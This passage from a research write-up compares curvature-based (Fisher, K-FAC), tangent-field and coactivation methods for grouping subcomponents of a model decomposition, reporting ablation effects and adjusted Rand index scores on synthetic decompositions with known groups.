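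Removing K-FAC's or tangent-field's groups did less damage to unrelated text than removing coactivation's, possibly because coactivation's selected groups contain more or larger subcomponents, which would make them more necessary and more disruptive. Comparing groups of equal size would help rule this out. Mayner had planned a separate test of how groups interact, using closely matched pairs, but it produced no result because coactivation's groups yielded no such pairs.

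### A case where the Fisher did better

Curvature beat coactivation on 27 artificial decompositions that Mayner built with known groups. Fisher cosine had an adjusted Rand index of 0.36 and K-FAC 0.31, while coactivation was at chance. But coactivation also ranked pairs no better than chance, so it was not an informative baseline for the Fisher. Mayner treats the result as a check that the Fisher measure can work, and warns against assuming that it will work whenever coactivation fails.

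In another set of artificial cases, he varied how often two mechanisms were active together and how similar their effects on the output were. The Fisher did worst on mechanisms that responded to unrelated inputs but had the same effect on the output, where coactivation scored 0.48 higher. When the inputs were partly correlated, the gap fell to 0.22. Across all the cases, the Fisher scored 0.16 higher on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.34, so the overall difference could be due to chance.
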